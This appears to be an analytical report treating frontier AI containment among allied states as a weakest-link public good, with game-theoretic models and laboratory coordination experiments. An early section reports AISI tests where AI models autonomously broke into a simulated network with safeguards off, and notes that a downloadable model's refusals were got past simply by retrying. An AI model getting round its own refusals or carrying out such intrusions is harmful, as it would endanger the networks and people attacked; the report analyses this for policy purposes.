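# Frontier AI containment as a weakest-link public good among allies

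## What the allies are trying to contain

Frontier AI containment is the effort to keep the most dangerous capabilities of advanced AI systems from actors outside an agreed group of states. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The group is loosely defined and centres on the United States, home to OpenAI and other leading developers. It also includes allied states whose firms supply the chips and chipmaking machines those developers need, or whose institutions have access to the models. All of these states would be worse off if a hostile government or a criminal gang obtained such a capability, and a lapse in any one of them could be enough to let that happen. Economists use the term "weakest-link public good" for a shared benefit that a single member's lapse can undo. They developed the theory around examples such as flood defences and convoys, and few published models apply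 it to AI, so each step in applying it here needs checking.

Containment among allies concerns who can get hold of an AI system. Writers on AI safety also use the word for confining a system to the computers it runs on.

### One dangerous capability

Breaking into computer networks is the clearest current case. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results for two OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had reported only that April that a model had, for the first time, got through a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

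The break-ins were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models: AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore not evidence that someone with an ordinary subscription could do the same to a real company.

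The missing safeguards make the test more relevant to containment, though. Developers prevent much misuse from outside the model, by monitoring customers' requests, screening them with other programs and limiting what each user can do. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that these measures depend on controlling access to the model, so they cannot reliably carry over to one that anyone may download. They would not carry over to a stolen copy either. A stolen copy would keep the refusals that the developer trained into it, but these can be easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone may download, sometimes refused to take software apart, but trying again was enough to get past the refusal. A thief running GPT-6.2 Astra on private machines would have something close to the version that AISI tested.

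It is less certain how long such a theft would matter. Openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones, but the lag has been shrinking. It was 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, and The Decoder put it at about four months in 2026. AISI warned that this did not indicate whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. On these figures, even perfect containment of one model would give the allies only a temporary lead of some months, during which defenders with access to the strongest models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

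### Weights, compute and the states that supply them

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*. Training starts with nearly random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. The finished weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's help. Even a trillion weights fit on a portable drive.

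Training also takes *compute*, the processing power of many advanced chips working together in data centres, often for months. Running a finished model takes far less. An outsider who wants a dangerous capability can therefore try to copy the weights and avoid training a model, or gather enough chips to train a comparable one. Containment has to cover both routes, as well as access to the models themselves, which is why it involves so many states.

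The chips pass through several countries on their way to a data centre. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of the chips developers use for training, and American firms own many of the biggest data centres. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, printing circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer. The finest layers require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Japanese firms are strong in other parts of the process. Tokyo Electron builds machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the printed pattern, and other Japanese companies make the chemicals. Each finished AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory.

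All five are *supplier states*, states whose firms make something a frontier developer needs and could sell it to outsiders. Their governments can require a licence for an export and refuse to grant it, though they do not run the firms. Each government largely decides for itself how strictly to control exports.

Britain supplies little of this hardware, but it also has a role in containment. According to Constantin, AISI, a British government institute, tested the American model GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release and with the cyber safeguards off. Containing the model therefore depended partly on AISI's own security practices.

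### Why containment is a public good

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they paid for it, and one member's use does not leave less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good, because a fish caught by one boat is gone for the others. Nor is a satellite network, because its operator can shut out anyone who has not paid.

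Containment fits the definition of a public good well. If a criminal gang has no copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, hospitals in Osaka and Rotterdam are both safe from attack with that copy, and protecting one does not make the other less safe. Washington could not limit this protection to countries that have done their share. OpenAI can, however, grant or refuse access to the model customer by customer. An ally could lose its access as a penalty for carelessness, but it would still benefit from whatever protection the others' care provides.

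Some allies already describe the danger as shared. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in computer networks within months rather than years. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, recalls that alert but cautions that, although AI is uncovering software flaws at a surging rate, experts have not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that use them. The five governments agree on a forecast, but containment also depends on the main chip suppliers, and only the United States belongs to both groups. The Dutch and South Korean governments may not weigh the danger as heavily as the British government does.

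### The island and its lowest dyke

How much of a public good a group ends up with depends on how its members' separate efforts combine. Economists call the formula an *aggregation rule*. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ stand for the efforts of *n* members and *X* for the total amount of the good, the three standard rules are:

- **Sum:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Every unit of effort counts the same, whoever makes it.
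- **Weakest link:** *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The total equals the smallest effort.
- **Best shot:** *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The total equals the largest effort.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the weakest-link rule in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a round, low-lying island. Each inhabitant owns a slice of land and decides how high a dyke to build along its stretch of coast. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. Suppose Carl builds a dyke one metre high and the others build theirs to three metres. If the sea rises by a metre and a half, it comes in over Carl's stretch and floods all four. The island's protection depends on its lowest dyke, not on the tallest or on the ten metres the owners have built in total. Adding a metre to Carl's dyke would protect everyone from a sea twice as high as before, while Andy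 would waste his money by adding a metre to his own.

Other tasks on the island would follow the other rules. When the four bail out a flooded common field, their work adds up, so Andy can make up for what Carl doesn't do. If they each build a tower to watch for storms, only the tallest one matters, so three of them didn't need to build.

The difference changes each owner's incentives. In the flooded field Carl can *free-ride*, which means enjoying the good while leaving the work to others, but he can't do this with the dykes because his own land floods along with the rest. If he still builds a low dyke, he may have less to lose from a flood than his neighbours, or building may cost him more. He may also expect Dawn to build low, which would make a high dyke useless to him. Similarly, an ally might have weak AI controls because it feels less threatened, because its firms would lose more sales,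 or because it doubts the others will keep their word.

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* credits Hirshleifer with coining the term "weakest-link" and extends it to computer security, power grids and oil pipelines, where the failure of a single component may disable the whole system. For containment, the relevant effort is *carefulness*, meaning how well a state guards model weights, polices exports and checks who gets access to models. The weakest-link rule fits weights best, since one stolen copy is as useful as a hundred and it makes no difference which ally lost it. For smuggled chips, the total across all allies seems to matter more, because a rival needs a great many of them. Applying the rule to AI extends Hirshleifer's theory, so it has to be justified separately for each kind of leak.

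The island is a flawed example because, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a worried owner can build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland side. If a square island is divided into two equal halves, a dyke along the coast of one half is as long as two sides of the square, and a dyke all the way around that half is as long as three. The careful owner then pays 50% more for a dyke of any given height, but no longer depends on his neighbour. If the neighbour also wants protection, he can use the inner wall for free, and the two of them build five sides' worth of dyke where a joint plan would have needed four.

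States can also strengthen their defences at home. After the AISI result, Constantin reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A company that fixes its own network is safer whichever ally lets a model leak. Such defences help against some dangers more than others, and no national defence would contain a contagious pathogen if a leaked model helped someone make one. Better defences at home could also weaken the common effort somewhat, because a well-protected ally has less to lose from a leak and so less reason to prevent one.

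### Safety for the world, containment for a group

Blomquist and colleagues have applied the same three rules to AI safety, by which they mean measures against accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. They put shared standards for safety assessment under the sum rule, and add that wide participation keeps developers from moving to places with laxer standards. They put basic safety capabilities and monitoring under the weakest-link rule because unsafe development in one country could endanger every country, as a disease outbreak can. Their example for the best-shot rule is a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, because one team could make the breakthrough and everyone could then use it.

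Blomquist and colleagues have in mind a good that is wider than containment and partly at odds with it. The sixteen authors, who include researchers at institutions in Beijing, Shanghai and Oxford, ask how to provide safety for everyone, whereas a containment group provides a benefit by withholding something from outsiders. The two aims conflict because of what the authors call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for seeing inside a model help people to oversee it and may also help them to build a stronger one, so a state that shares its safety research may also be spreading capability. They suggest trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure as ways around this, but allies focused on containment would be tempted just to share less.

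The paper also describes political limits. Treating safety as everybody's business could let the few developers and states with the most power over it avoid responsibility. Governments guard their sovereignty, find it hard to verify what others do, and fear that competitors will spend on offensive systems while they spend on safety. Countries that mainly use AI from abroad may regard safety requirements as rules made without them that slow their development. Most of this applies to allies too, in milder form. The worry about diluted responsibility applies least because, under the weakest-link rule, safety depends on the least careful member, which may be a supplier with little say over the models it helps make possible.

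No state can provide a weakest-link good alone, no matter how much it would gain. The paper suggests that great powers might value AI safety enough to provide it whatever other states do, as single states sometimes do with other public goods, but this cannot work for containment. However well the United States guards its own laboratories and exports, it gets no more containment than its least careful ally allows, so it has to find a way to change what that ally does.

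From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and some members repeatedly took less care than they had agreed to. CoCom's history is the longest record of allies breaking a shared policy of denial, and of the threats, payments and inspections that other members used in response. As with CoCom, the practical question for AI is how to get the least careful ally to take more care.

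## The weakest-link game with unequal members

Suppose two countries want to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, and each guards the sources on its own territory. The enemy will try the least guarded source and, once armed, may attack either country. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) opens with this case, which is closer to AI containment than the island and its dykes. The smallest effort matters so much here because the adversary looks for it. The theorems below hold for public goods in general, and this report applies them to AI.

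### What each member wants

Take three allies, A, B and C. Each chooses its carefulness *x*ᵢ, which can be zero or more, without seeing what the others choose. Member *i* then receives

*b*ᵢ · min(*x*) − (*c*ᵢ/2) · *x*ᵢ²

The first term is the benefit. Min(*x*) is the lowest level of care in the group, which is also the containment everyone gets, and *b*ᵢ is the value member *i* puts on each unit of it. The second term is the cost of the member's own care, such as guards, licensing officers and lost sales, and *c*ᵢ sets how steeply that cost rises. Because *x*ᵢ is squared, doubling care quadruples its cost. Precautions therefore get more expensive as a member adds them, from cheap early ones to late ones such as giving up a whole export market.

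Now suppose all three members take the same level of care, *x*. Raising *x* increases member *i*'s benefit at the rate *b*ᵢ and its cost at the rate *c*ᵢ*x*. The member's preferred common level is where the two rates are equal, at *x* = *b*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. In the example, *c* is 1 for everyone and *b* is 12 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, so A would like everyone at 12, B at 6 and C at 2. The numbers are invented and don't describe actual states.

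Only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters here. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* similarly finds, using a slightly different payoff function meant for computer security, that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability under the weakest-link rule. This member may not be the one that values containment least. If A's firms sold heavily to the outsider and its *c* were 8, A would prefer a level of 1.5 and become the weakest link, even though it values containment six times as much as C.

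### Many equilibria

Suppose A expects the less careful of B and C to choose 5. If A chooses less than 5, it sets the group's level and would gain by doing more. If A chooses more than 5, it spends effort on care that protects nobody. So A chooses 5. A would match any level up to 12 but go no higher. B would match up to 6, and C up to 2.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no member can gain by changing its own choice alone. In equilibrium, all three members must be at the same level, since anyone above the minimum is wasting money, and that level can't be higher than 2, because C would cut back. Every common level from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. If all three are at 1, a member that goes higher alone gets nothing for it, and a member that goes lower loses containment worth more to it than the money saved. If all three are at 0, no member can produce any containment by going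 higher alone. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove more generally that the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest preferred level in the group.

The payoffs at several common levels are:

| Common level | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 2 (best equilibrium) | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |
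| 4 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 56 |
| 6 | 54 | 18 | −6 | 66 |
| 6.67 (joint optimum) | 57.8 | 17.8 | −8.9 | 66.7 |
| 12 | 72 | 0 | −48 | 24 |

All three allies' payoffs rise as their common level of care increases from 0 to 2, so they all prefer 2 to any other equilibrium. Varian thinks it natural to expect that outcome, but it is not guaranteed, because a member that takes more care than the others is worse off for it.

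Suppose the group has been at 1 and is discussing a move to 2. A member that moves while another stays behind raises its cost from 0.5 to 2 and gets no extra containment, so it loses 1.5. If everyone moves, A gains 10.5, B gains 4.5 and C gains 0.5. A should move if it thinks the probability that the others will move is above 1/8. The threshold is 1/4 for B and 3/4 for C. C wants the least containment, but it also needs the most reassurance before it will provide even that amount. In laboratory experiments, groups often get stuck below the best equilibrium.

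### When one member truly wants less

The best common level for the three together is the one that maximizes the sum of their payoffs, assuming they measure them in a common unit such as money. At a common level *x* the total is 20*x* − (3/2)*x*², which is largest at *x* = 20/3, or about 6.67 (in general, the sum of the *b*s divided by the sum of the *c*s). The total there is 66.7, almost twice the 34 of the best equilibrium. Compared with that equilibrium, A gains 35.8 and B gains 7.8, but C loses 10.9.

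An agreement among the three on 6.67 is not an equilibrium, because C could drop back to 2 and recover its loss. A and B would then be contributing 6.67 but getting the benefit of only 2. That would leave A with 1.8 and B with −10.2, so they would cut back too. Letting A, the most worried member, decide would not help either, because at its preferred level of 12 the total is only 24, less than at C's preferred level.

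The group can therefore fall short in two ways. Its members may fail to coordinate and end up at 0.5 or 1 when all of them would prefer 2. Or they may reach 2 and stay there because C wants no more. In the example, the two shortfalls matter about equally, because moving from 0 to 2 is worth 34 to the group and moving from 2 to 6.67 is worth another 32.7. Promises and consultation may fix a failure to coordinate, since each member wants to do its part if the others will. They give C no reason to go above 2, because that is already the level it prefers.

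An ally with weak controls may say it would tighten them if everyone else did. It may mean this, or it may be counting on another ally to refuse, and from outside it can be hard to tell which. The difference shows in whether it tightens its controls once the others have tightened theirs.

Identical members face only the coordination problem. If A, B and C all had *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, each would prefer a level of 6, and the joint optimum would be 18/3, which is also 6, so the members could gain nothing beyond the best equilibrium. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, prove this for a broad family of benefit and cost functions, assuming that members find the best equilibrium. Varian shows that it holds for any number of members. The members need not be identical, as long as they have the same ratio of *b* to *c*. A large ally and a small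 one can want the same level if the large one's benefits and costs are both ten times as big.

The result reverses when members prefer different levels of containment. Caparrós and Finus let members form a coalition that maximises its joint payoff, and ask whether any member would rather leave. Without payments between members, every coalition that raises containment above the best equilibrium breaks up. A coalition can raise the level only by including the member that wants the least containment, and that member does better outside. In the example, A and B together gain four times what C loses, so they could compensate C and still be better off.

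In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) corrected his original 1983 diagram of this game, in which he had drawn the wrong shape for the members' indifference curves, the lines joining outcomes that a member likes equally well. In the corrected two-member diagram, the curves showing each member's best reply to the other coincide from zero up to the lower of their preferred levels, then separate. The overlap is the range of equilibria, and he put the outcome at its upper end, as he had in 1983.

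In the correction, Hirshleifer also compared the range between the two preferred levels to a "contract curve", along which one party can gain only at the other's expense, and placed the efficient point inside it. For A, B and C, this range runs from 2 to 12. B sides with A up to 6 and with C above 6.

### Free riding under the other rules

Like Carl on the island, C can't free-ride under the weakest-link rule. A and B also stop at 2, so C gets only as much containment as it matches with its own care.

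Suppose instead that containment were the sum of the three efforts, with the same benefits and costs. Each member would then choose *b*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ whatever the others did, so A would choose 12, B 6 and C 2. C would take as much care as before but enjoy 20 units of containment, 18 of them from its allies. A and B would have a grievance, though each would also enjoy more containment than it contributed. In Varian's version of the sum rule, where each unit of effort costs the same and extra reliability is worth less and less, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride.

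Under the maximum rule, only the largest effort counts. In one equilibrium for the three allies, A chooses 12 and the others choose 0. A and B each get 72, and C gets 24. Cornes and Hartley show that in every equilibrium of this kind of game, a single member provides its preferred amount and the rest provide nothing, so the only dispute is over who that member will be. In their example of two equally rich members with the same tastes, the contributor gets a payoff of 16 and the other member gets 32.

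According to Varian's summary of the 1983 article, Hirshleifer found that as members join, the shortfall gets worse under the sum rule, while the actual and efficient amounts both stay roughly constant under the weakest-link rule. That is reassuring only if the new members resemble the existing ones. Varian adds that when costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows. If a fourth ally with *b* = 1 joined A, B and C, the best equilibrium would fall from 2 to 1.

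### When costs are secret

The analysis so far assumes that each ally knows exactly what the others want. Real governments can only guess how much a partner's chip firms would lose from a new control, or how its intelligence agencies rate the threat. Barbieri and Malueg study a game in which each member knows its own cost per unit of effort but knows only the probabilities of the costs the others might have.

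Secrecy lowers effort even in the best available equilibrium. Extra effort is useful only if all the other members do at least as much, so a member discounts its benefit by the chance that they will. When effort varies with cost, a member with unit cost *c* raises its effort until *v*′ · *H* = *c*, where *v*′ is the value of one more unit of the good and *H* is the probability that every other member has lower costs and so will do more. If it knew the others would match it, it would continue until *v*′ = *c*.

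Members can provide much less of the good when they don't know each other's costs. Suppose two members each value a level *G* of the good at *G* − *G*²/2. Their unit costs are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and each cost has a probability of √*c* of being below *c*. If the members knew each other's costs, they could both choose 1 minus the higher cost, which averages 1/2. When costs are secret, a member with a cost of 1/4 chooses 1/2, although it would prefer that both choose 3/4, and the average level of the good falls to 1/3.

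The outcome is even worse if all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each member then contributes only as much as a partner with the highest possible cost would. In this example that amount is zero, so neither contributes anything, whereas their contributions would average 1/3 if costs were known.

Barbieri and Malueg show that if one of two members becomes likely to have higher costs, the other takes less care too, even though its own situation hasn't changed. A report that C's chip industry is under strain could therefore make B more lax before C has relaxed any controls. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that everyone benefits when even one member's costs become likely to be lower, but that making members more alike can leave them worse off.

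Communication helps if it is detailed enough. When members can announce their exact costs before choosing, Barbieri and Malueg find an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth and the group does as well as if costs were public. Members have reason to be truthful because the group settles at the level preferred by the member with the highest cost. A member that exaggerates its cost may lower the group's level below the one it wants, and a member that understates its cost may be held to a higher level than it wants.

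Members learn nothing from one another's vague messages. If they can say only whether their situation is favourable or unfavourable, each will say "favourable" to encourage the others. This is a real obstacle for allies, because security services have good reasons to be vague about what they know. Truthful reporting also depends on members not paying one another. If C expected A to compensate it for its costs, it would have a reason to overstate them.

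### Rules close to the minimum

A strict minimum is an extreme case, and containment may only come close to it. A second careless ally probably makes a leak somewhat more likely even if the most careless one matters most. Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the ground between the sum and the minimum:

*X* = (*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ + … + *x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, *X* is the plain sum of the efforts. As ρ falls toward −∞, the smallest effort counts for more, and in the limit *X* equals the smallest effort. For finite negative values of ρ, the good is a *weaker-link* good, meaning that the smallest effort counts most but the others still count.

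Cornes and Hartley prove that, under standard assumptions, each of these in-between rules has a single equilibrium apart from the one in which nobody contributes. This suggests choosing among the strict rule's many equilibria by moving ρ towards the limit and tracking the single equilibrium. For identical members, it approaches a level inside the range of weakest-link equilibria but below the highest, and that level is lower in larger groups.

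When efforts are nearly equal, one member's extra unit of care raises containment by only a fraction of a unit, and these fractions add up to one across the group. Three identical members each get a third of a unit of containment for an extra unit of care, so they behave as though containment were worth a third of its real value to them. If all three had *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, they would settle at 2, although all of them would prefer 6.

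The same method applies to A, B and C. Each member stops where its fraction times *b*ᵢ equals *c*ᵢ*x*, so its fraction must be *x* divided by its preferred level. The fractions add up to one, so *x*/12 + *x*/6 + *x*/2 = 1, which gives *x* = 4/3. The total payoff is 24, compared with 34 at the best weakest-link equilibrium. Adding a fourth ally as keen as A would lower the level to 1.2, but would change nothing under the strict rule. The method selects an equilibrium and isn't evidence that governments would behave this way, but it suggests that a level of 2 is optimistic even as a forecast of what A, B and C would do without help.

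### Leaders and self-enforcing arrangements

Much of the coordination problem goes away if members move one after another and can see what the earlier ones did. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one. If A goes first and chooses 2, B can match it knowing that C will too, since C has no reason to do less. A wouldn't choose more, because it knows C will stop at 2. *Leadership and the Aggregation of International Collective Action* (Arce, 2001) finds that a related idea, "leading by example", can produce cooperation without a binding agreement. The leader makes an intermediate contribution alone, and the others match it from then on. Both kinds of leadership require followers to see how careful the leader has been, which is harder with the security of a data centre than with the height of a dyke.

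Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, look for arrangements that enforce themselves in weaker-link games. In one of their examples two identical members each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. The payoffs are as follows, with the row member's first:

| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Gives 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
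| **Gives 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Both members would be better off at 2 and 2 than at 1 and 1, but neither outcome is an equilibrium. If they act independently and don't randomise, one member gives 1 and the other gives nothing, and their payoffs are 1 and 3 respectively.

Now suppose an institution picks one of three requests at random, with equal chances: both members give 2, the first gives 2 and the second 1, or the first gives 1 and the second 2. It tells each member only its own part. A member asked for 1 knows the other has been asked for 2, so its best reply is to give 1. A member asked for 2 doesn't know whether the other will give 1 or 2, and this uncertainty keeps it from cutting back. On average each member gets 3.67, more than either got before. Arce and Sandler interpret this as a formal account of how political leaders and international institutions coordinate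 expectations.

The arrangement is barely stable, though. A member asked to contribute 2 has an expected payoff of 3.25 whether it contributes 2, 1 or nothing. It gains nothing by disobeying, but a slight rise in its costs would make it disobey.

The example also relies on the weaker-link rule and on identical members. When Arce and Sandler halve one member's unit cost, a better equilibrium appears without any help, in which the member with the lower cost gives 2, the other gives 1, and both get 4.5. They note that this can't happen under a strict weakest-link rule. The members then still match each other's contributions, and the one with the higher cost sets the level.

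For the same reason, no signal could raise C's carefulness above 2 in the main example. Whatever levels A and B choose, C is better off at 2 than at any higher level, so it would ignore an instruction to go higher. To get more care from C, A and B would have to change its payoffs, by rewarding extra care or penalising the lack of it.

An agreement could look successful even if it only codified the best equilibrium. Arce and Sandler point to the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. On average, the signatories had already made two thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty. Similarly, A, B and C might fully comply with a containment agreement that required a carefulness of 2, but the agreement would still miss almost half of the possible gain.

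## How groups behave in weakest-link experiments

In theory, A, B and C could settle at any common level of care between 0 and 2. Since the 1980s, economists have paid people to play games like this in laboratories to see which equilibrium they reach. Pairs usually reach a good one, but larger groups that can't communicate tend to end up at the worst, even when every member would earn more at the best.

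### Free riding under the three rules

Hirshleifer's theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction under all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Gillet and Van Vugt, who study leadership in weakest-link games, report that the players were in pairs. The results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when players moved in turn, but players got only part of the way to the predicted outcome when they chose at the same time by sealed bid.

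The gap between the protocols fits Varian's finding that, for a weakest-link good, only the best equilibrium remains when players move in turn. A player who submits a sealed bid has to guess what the other player will do.

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, measured free riding under the sum and best-shot rules. Their 126 subjects played 14 rounds in changing pairs, buying units of a public good at ten cents each. If players cared only about money, one member of each pair would buy eight or nine units and the other none. In the last five rounds this happened in 61% of best-shot games, but in only 17% of sum games where players moved in turn and 1% of those where they chose simultaneously. Andreoni and his co-authors conclude that people resist a lopsided outcome when a more equal one would leave the worse-off player with more money.

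Under the weakest-link rule, fairness and self-interest point the same way, so when larger groups fail, free riding is not the reason.

### A falling minimum

The best-known weakest-link experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16 and could not talk to each other. In each of ten rounds every student chose an effort from 1 to 7, then learned the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 for each unit of his or her own. Some of the possible earnings were:

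| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any level from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the students would all earn the most if everyone chose 7. Crawford (1997) reports in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that 31% of them chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. Within ten rounds 72% had dropped to 1, and 1 was the most common final choice in every group. A group with everyone at 1 earned little more than half of what it could have earned at 7.

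The students seem to have understood the game. Some groups went on to play a version in which effort cost nothing, so nobody could lose by choosing 7. In that version 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought back the cost of ten cents a unit, 84% of the students fell to 1 within five rounds, even though they had just succeeded together.

Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, while effort showed no clear trend among those who changed partners every round. With a fixed partner, choosing 7 and losing money for a round or two can be worthwhile, because the partner may see this and follow.

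### Why caution wins

Suppose a student considers only efforts of 7 and 1. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7, but $0.10 if even one person chooses 1. So 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that *all* the others choose it is above one half.

A student with one partner has reason to choose 7 if she thinks the partner is more likely than not to choose it. With 15 others choosing independently, she must think each of them is more than 95% likely to choose 7. The five supplier states and Britain would form a group of six, where the threshold is 87%. The other members face the same calculation, so a student who thinks well of them may still choose 1 because she doubts that they trust one another.

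Crawford's 1991 paper also explains why a large group doesn't recover from a slip. If everyone is at 7 and one person drops to 1, the others would earn more at 1, and they will follow if they expect the low choice to continue. In randomly matched pairs, one person's slip hurts only one partner, and high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half of the players stick to it.

Effort doesn't decline in the same way under a less demanding rule. In a companion experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, earnings depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one low choice did little harm. These groups settled at their initial median, which was usually below the best one. The comparison is imperfect because, as Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?*, the median game also had a different scale of penalties for deviating from the group, including outright losses.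 Still, the result suggests that a weaker-link good, for which other members' efforts also count, would be less prone to collapse.

Other experimenters have reproduced the fall to the lowest effort level in groups of 6 to 14. Gillet and Van Vugt write that groups of two and three do well and that problems begin in groups larger than three. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six directly and found that the smaller groups coordinated better. Six allies would be a small group for an international agreement, but groups of that size already have difficulty coordinating in the laboratory.

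### When nobody knows how much care is enough

In the Texas experiment, each increase in the group's lowest effort was worth the same amount. Guarding model weights may be more like meeting a threshold, because security either stops a particular thief or doesn't, and the allies can't know in advance how much security is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested a game of this kind with university students in Vienna.

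The students played in groups of ten, with 20 tokens each. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each to contribute and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually, while under the sum rule only the group's total counted.

Some groups knew the threshold, which was 15 tokens per person or 150 in total. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20 per person, or from 100 to 200 in total. Students first played without communicating. They then moved to new groups, without learning how the first round had gone, and told each other how much they intended to give. These pledges weren't binding. The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

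| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Part of the drop under uncertainty would occur even if all ten members gave 15 tokens, because they would then reach the uncertain threshold about 55% of the time under the weakest-link rule and about half the time under the sum rule. With pledges, the sum groups reached it about that often, but the weakest-link groups reached it far less often.

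Weakest-link players gave about the same on average whether or not they knew the threshold. With a known threshold, 99% of them gave at least 15 tokens. With an uncertain one, 17% gave fewer than 15 and 5% gave nothing, and the other members couldn't make up for them. In four groups out of ten, at least one person gave so little that the group was certain to fail. Even a narrow threshold range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the success rate with pledges to 46%.

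Theory gave no reason to expect this pattern. When the range is wide, the only symmetric equilibrium for self-interested players under the sum rule is to give nothing, because each person's tokens barely change the odds. Under the weakest-link rule, every equal contribution from 10 to 20 is still an equilibrium. The players could have coordinated on any of these, but they had more ways to misjudge one another.

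Carlsson and colleagues had only ten groups in most versions of the game. Their result for the sum rule also conflicts with a similar, earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which uncertainty cut the success rate under that rule from 80% to 7%. In a later experiment by the same researchers, players gave only about half of what they had pledged, while the Vienna students mostly kept their pledges. Groups may therefore succeed under the sum rule despite uncertainty only when people keep their promises. The weakest-link groups did badly even though their members generally kept their pledges.

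A written standard might give allies a known threshold. "Store weights only on machines that meet this list of requirements" is easier to coordinate on than "be careful enough". A standard would help members match each other's precautions, although the list might still be too short to stop a capable thief.

### What repairs coordination

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed the Texas study and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The early experiments had removed most of what people normally use to coordinate, and restoring some of it usually helped. The survey mostly gives the direction of each effect rather than its size, because experimenters had changed too many things at once for anyone to pool their results.

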